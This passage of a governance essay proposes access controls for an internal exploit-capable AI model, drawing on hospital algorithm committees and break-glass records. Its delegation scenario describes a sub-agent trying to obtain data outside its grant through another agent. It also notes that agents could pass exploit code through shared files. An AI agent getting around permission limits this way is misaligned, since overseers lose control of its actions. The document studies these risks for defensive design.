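The decision rule supports different controls for different kinds of internal access. Once someone has copied a model's weights, later review can do almost nothing, so prior approval is easy to justify even if theft by an employee is very unlikely. Routine work by agents is more like the antibiotic example, because mistakes are fairly common and a company can often repair the damage. Later review is better for most of this work, but an agent should need a person's approval before it deletes backups. That person's bonus or promotion should not depend on the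 agent's project.

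## Hospital committees for algorithms, and a worked entry for an AI capability

Some hospitals have committees that review clinical algorithms, such as a program that estimates sepsis risk, before doctors may rely on them. These committees are the nearest precedent for a developer that wants to put its AI capabilities through a formulary process, although the software they review is much less dangerous.

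### Committees in Michigan, North Carolina and Florida

At the University of Michigan's health system, anyone who wants to introduce an AI tool is supposed to get an endorsement before asking for technical staff or putting the tool into use. Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, at least six of the nine voting departments must attend, and the vote must be unanimous, so a single department can block a tool. Voting members work in fields such as nursing, radiology and ethics, while pharmacy sends only non-voting members.

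The co-chairs first check that the tool meets a real need, that the health system does not already have something similar, and that there are reliable data to test it. The committee can then have the tool run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should use it. The committee may test several similar models this way, but prefers to adopt only one for each clinical task. The charter's procedure ends with the decision and any request for funding, and does not set a date for reviewing the tool again.

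Duke University's health system puts more weight on checks after adoption. In 2022, a committee and three subcommittees were overseeing 52 algorithms from development through everyday use, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes a silent evaluation that is also part of Duke's process. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists the evidence a team might submit, including a fact sheet for users and a record of changes to the tool's inputs, alert threshold or intended decisions. Lowering the threshold can make the same program send far more alerts, much as raising a drug's dose can change its risk.

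Eric Poon, who co-chairs Duke's committee, says of the health system's roughly 80 AI products, "We don't ask for a mountain of evidence up front" (Wicklund, 2025, *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance*). He expects some products to fail and wants to find out quickly. This approach is reasonable for a tool in a silent test, whose mistakes do not affect treatment, but riskier once doctors act on its output.

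The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa approved a charter for its AI committee in July 2021. *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (Borkowski, Jakey and colleagues, 2022) describes seven subcommittees, one of which evaluates commercial products. That subcommittee asks what medical problem a product solves, who will use it, how it could fail, whether it meets the rules, who will maintain it and whether the benefit justifies the cost. The hospital had adopted two products, which make X-rays or scans easier to read by suppressing bones or blood vessels in the image.

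None of the three hospitals says it modeled its committee on the pharmacy and therapeutics committee. Tampa based its ethics guidelines on World Health Organization documents. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different model from hospital pharmacy, the antibiotic stewardship program. It notes that rules to deal with antibiotic resistance came about 75 years after Alexander Fleming identified its harms. The algorithm committees mostly decide whether the hospital should use a tool and for what, which resembles adding a drug to the formulary more than approving meropenem for one patient.

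### Sepsis alerts and the case for rechecking

The descriptions of these committees do not cover whether patients did better. Borkowski and colleagues give no results for the two imaging products, and the growth in Duke's portfolio shows only that the committee has not stopped adoption. Kim, Boag and colleagues interviewed 89 people, mostly from health systems that included Duke and Michigan. They learned that organizations often abandon tools that prove too expensive, impractical or unsuccessful in a pilot, but they did not count how often this happened.

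The evidence that hospitals need to recheck algorithms is better. McCall reports in *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine* that Michigan researchers found that a sepsis tool flagged nonexistent cases and missed real ones. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model jumped at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Events outside a hospital's control could therefore sharply change the workload the tool creates for staff. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, headed Michigan's committee.

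A later evaluation covered 77,000 adults, of whom nearly 5% had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 87% of the time. But this calculation included predictions made after doctors might already have suspected sepsis, when an alert would be of little use. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a safeguard on whole conversations when it has to stop a request near the beginning.

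### Break-glass access to health records

Hospitals can lock certain patients' charts against staff who could normally read them. "Break-glass" access lets a user open a locked chart in special circumstances, such as an emergency. The American Medical Association's *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* explains that the user must log in again and give a specific reason, and that designated staff monitor each use. As with overrides on drug cabinets, this works only if people use it rarely enough for staff to check.

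Hospital staff often overuse exceptions to access controls. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital whose records system relied heavily on exceptions, and found that staff used them routinely. The log was huge, and many entries gave a standard or uninformative reason, so checking it for misuse was not feasible. The more informative entries still revealed needs that the hospital could meet with ordinary permissions.

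Australia's national system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict access to their records and lets clinicians override those restrictions if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. Australia's audit office, ANAO, found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, or about 0.1% of all access. The patient had restricted the record in only 8.2% of cases, so most users had declared an emergency when there was no restriction to override.

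The agency that runs the system asked providers to explain each use, but some did not reply, and some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law. At the time of the audit, the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Appendix A Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations* (2020) acknowledges that the agency had taken no further steps over incorrect use.

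By 2022, providers were using the override 6,557 times a year. The privacy regulator then surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used it that year, according to the central log, and 272 responded. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* reports that 65% of those who answered the question said they had not used it. Only 28% said they made a record every time, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. All but one of the organizations that kept records seemed to have missed some uses. The survey deliberately included some heavy users, so the percentages may not apply to every provider. But they suggest that an emergency route needs an automatic log and a named person who must read it.

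### An illustrative entry

The entry below is for an imaginary developer. It covers internal use of a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in a version without cybersecurity safeguards. The numbers are starting guesses. A committee of security, research and legal staff writes the entry and reviews it every six months.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Restricted capability | Finding and exploiting software flaws with the cybersecurity safeguards off. The biology and chemistry safeguards stay on. |
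| Permitted purposes | Measuring the model's cyber skills; testing company systems with their owner's written consent; investigating an attack on the company. |
| Banned uses | Any action against a system outside the company. Staff must use the ordinary version for routine programming. |
| Eligible staff | Security and model-testing employees who have completed training and three supervised sessions in the past year. Contractors are not eligible. |
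| Scope of a grant | One person, one project, a list of target systems, a description of the expected results, and a total of 20 agents and 500 computer-hours. |
| Agents | An agent may work under a person's grant but may not hold, request or extend one. It may pass some of its permissions to a sub-agent, which may not pass them on. |
| Logging | Software records every request, action and delegation where neither users nor agents can edit the record. Reviewers read all flagged sessions and a random 5% of the rest. |
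| Expiry | After 14 days, or when the project ends if that is sooner. Renewal needs a new application. |
| Approver | A trained reviewer who has a different manager from the applicant and gains nothing from the project. The target is a decision within four working hours. |
| Appeal | Two committee members who did not make the decision reply within two working days. Staff may appeal a refusal based on purpose, but not one based on missing training. |
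| Emergency route | A trained employee on the security rota may start a four-hour grant alone to investigate an attack. The employee logs in with a hardware key and types a reason. Software alerts the duty manager, who can end the grant or extend it once. A reviewer reads the full log the next working day. |
| Removing the restriction | The committee may drop prior approval if models that anyone can download match this one on cyber tests, and if reviewers have caught at least 90% of planted test requests over the past year. |

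The model runs on an isolated network that can reach only the systems listed in the grant. This limits the damage if the approver makes a mistake or the model misinterprets an instruction.

The entry requires approval for the two-week grant but not for each session, because reviewing every session in advance would interrupt the work far more often. The limit on appeals follows the one in Toledo's formulary rules.

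The committee could drop prior approval if outsiders can download an equally capable model, since refusing the model to the company's own security staff would then achieve little. The isolated network and the limit on agents would have to stay, because an agent could still damage the company's servers. A new model version, or a new tool that gives the model more reach, would need another review.

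The developer could also borrow the silent trial. For a month before the new rules are enforced, the software could record which requests they would block, while existing controls stay in force. The committee would learn whether the rules would stop routine work, and would have baseline figures to compare with later ones.

### An attack at 2 a.m.

A security engineer gets an alert at 2:10 a.m. that someone has broken into the company's code servers. She has found a malicious program but does not know how the intruder installed it. No approver is on duty. She logs in with her hardware key, types that the code servers are under attack, and gets access at once, and the duty manager gets a phone call.

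She copies the malicious program and the servers' logs into the isolated network. By 3:00 the model has identified the flaw the intruder used, and she repairs it herself. She then traces the attack to a rented computer abroad and wants an agent to break into it and delete the stolen files. The emergency route does not allow this, because it changes who must approve the work but not which systems it may access. The rented computer might belong to another victim. She calls the police and the company that owns the computer instead.

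Her grant ends at 6:10 unless the duty manager extends it. The next working day, a reviewer compares the log with her stated reason and checks that she used the model only for the attack. If several engineers keep using the emergency route for similar work, the committee should probably put an approver on duty at night.

The intruder could have stolen the engineer's key and claimed an emergency in her name, so the duty manager should phone her on a number the company already has, not just acknowledge a message. The attack might also disable the company's login system. The emergency route therefore needs a separate login that staff test regularly. When iPLEDGE's computer system failed in 2021, it quickly shut out legitimate users.

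### A project that drifts

A researcher receives a grant to measure how well the model finds known flaws in three old versions of a web browser. The expected result is a score for each version. In the second week, the model finds a promising new flaw, and he asks it to write a working exploit for the browser's current version. He is curious and thinks the exploit would make the evaluation more useful.

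Both tasks fit the broad purpose of measuring the model's cyber skills, so a reviewer who checked only that purpose would miss the change. Because the grant also names the three versions and the expected scores, the log shows that the work has moved outside the grant. Monitoring software flags the session, blocks further work on the current version and alerts a reviewer, who calls the researcher.

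The reviewer can approve a new grant if an exploit would answer a question that a report of the flaw would not. Otherwise, the researcher should stop and report the flaw to the browser's maker. Research often changes direction for good reasons, so one flag should not count against him.

Gradual expansion would be harder to catch. Suppose each renewal adds one more browser version and a slightly more powerful type of attack. Every step looks small if reviewers compare each application only with the previous one, so they should also compare it with the original. They should not accept "general security evaluation" as a purpose, since it would cover almost anything the researcher later decided to do.

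### An agent that delegates to another agent

An engineer has a grant to test the company's payroll system, with the payroll manager's consent. Her main agent starts a sub-agent to look for weaknesses on the login page. The main agent passes on permission to scan the page but not to try an exploit. The entry allows this, and the sub-agent's work counts toward the engineer's limits of 20 agents and 500 hours.

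The sub-agent then decides that it needs the employee database, which is outside the grant. It asks a different agent, which works for a colleague in human resources and can read the database. If the system checked only the second agent's permissions, it would release the data. The entry needs a rule for permissions across both chains:

permitted actions = engineer's grant ∩ sub-agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions

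The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in every set. The engineer's grant does not include the database, so the software blocks the request and displays the reason. She can apply for access herself, and the approver will see the whole request, including which agent requested the data. If the sub-agent instead tries to start another agent to get around the refusal, the software blocks that too, because a sub-agent may not delegate.

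These rules control agents' actions better than they control the information agents share. The sub-agent could write exploit code into a shared file, and an agent without a grant could later run it. The isolated network should have its own storage, and a person should check anything that leaves it. That check will be imperfect for thousands of lines of code, so the company should also limit which systems other agents can reach.

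### Figures to record from the first day

The developer should start recording before the rules take effect, because it cannot reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards.

| Figure | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Median approval time, and the time for the slowest tenth | Long waits give staff a reason to misuse the emergency route. |
| Refusal rate, and the share of refusals reversed on appeal | Many reversals suggest unclear rules or poor decisions by approvers. |
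| Emergency uses per person, and the share reviewed by the next working day | Frequent use suggests a gap in ordinary access. Missed reviews mean that nobody is checking. |
| Emergency uses for work that an existing grant already covered | A high share points to confusing software or poor training, as in Australia. |
| Share of applications that give each permitted purpose | A sudden shift may mean that staff have learned which words win approval. |
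| Use of this version and of other strong models | A fall here and a rise elsewhere suggests that staff have switched models. |
| Agents and computer-hours per grant | Grants that always reach the limit may be too small, or staff may be running more agents than the work needs. |
| Blocked delegations, and sessions outside the stated purpose | The causes show whether to change the rules, the training or the agents. |
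| Planted test requests caught, and accidents or near misses | These say more about safety than the number of refusals does. |

Changes in applicants' stated purposes need particularly careful interpretation. If applications that mention an attack on the company double in the week after reviewers tighten the rules for model testing, the company may be under attack, or researchers may have changed their wording. Diagnoses at the University of Virginia Hospital changed in the same way when doctors had to document an infection to prescribe an antibiotic. Security staff should compare the applications with their own record of attacks before deciding which explanation is right.

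A refusal rate based on few applications can also mislead. If approvers refuse 4 of 40 applications in the first month, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. A rise to 6 refusals the next month would be weak evidence that approvers had become stricter. The committee can read all ten refused applications in an afternoon, and would probably learn more from them than from the percentages.
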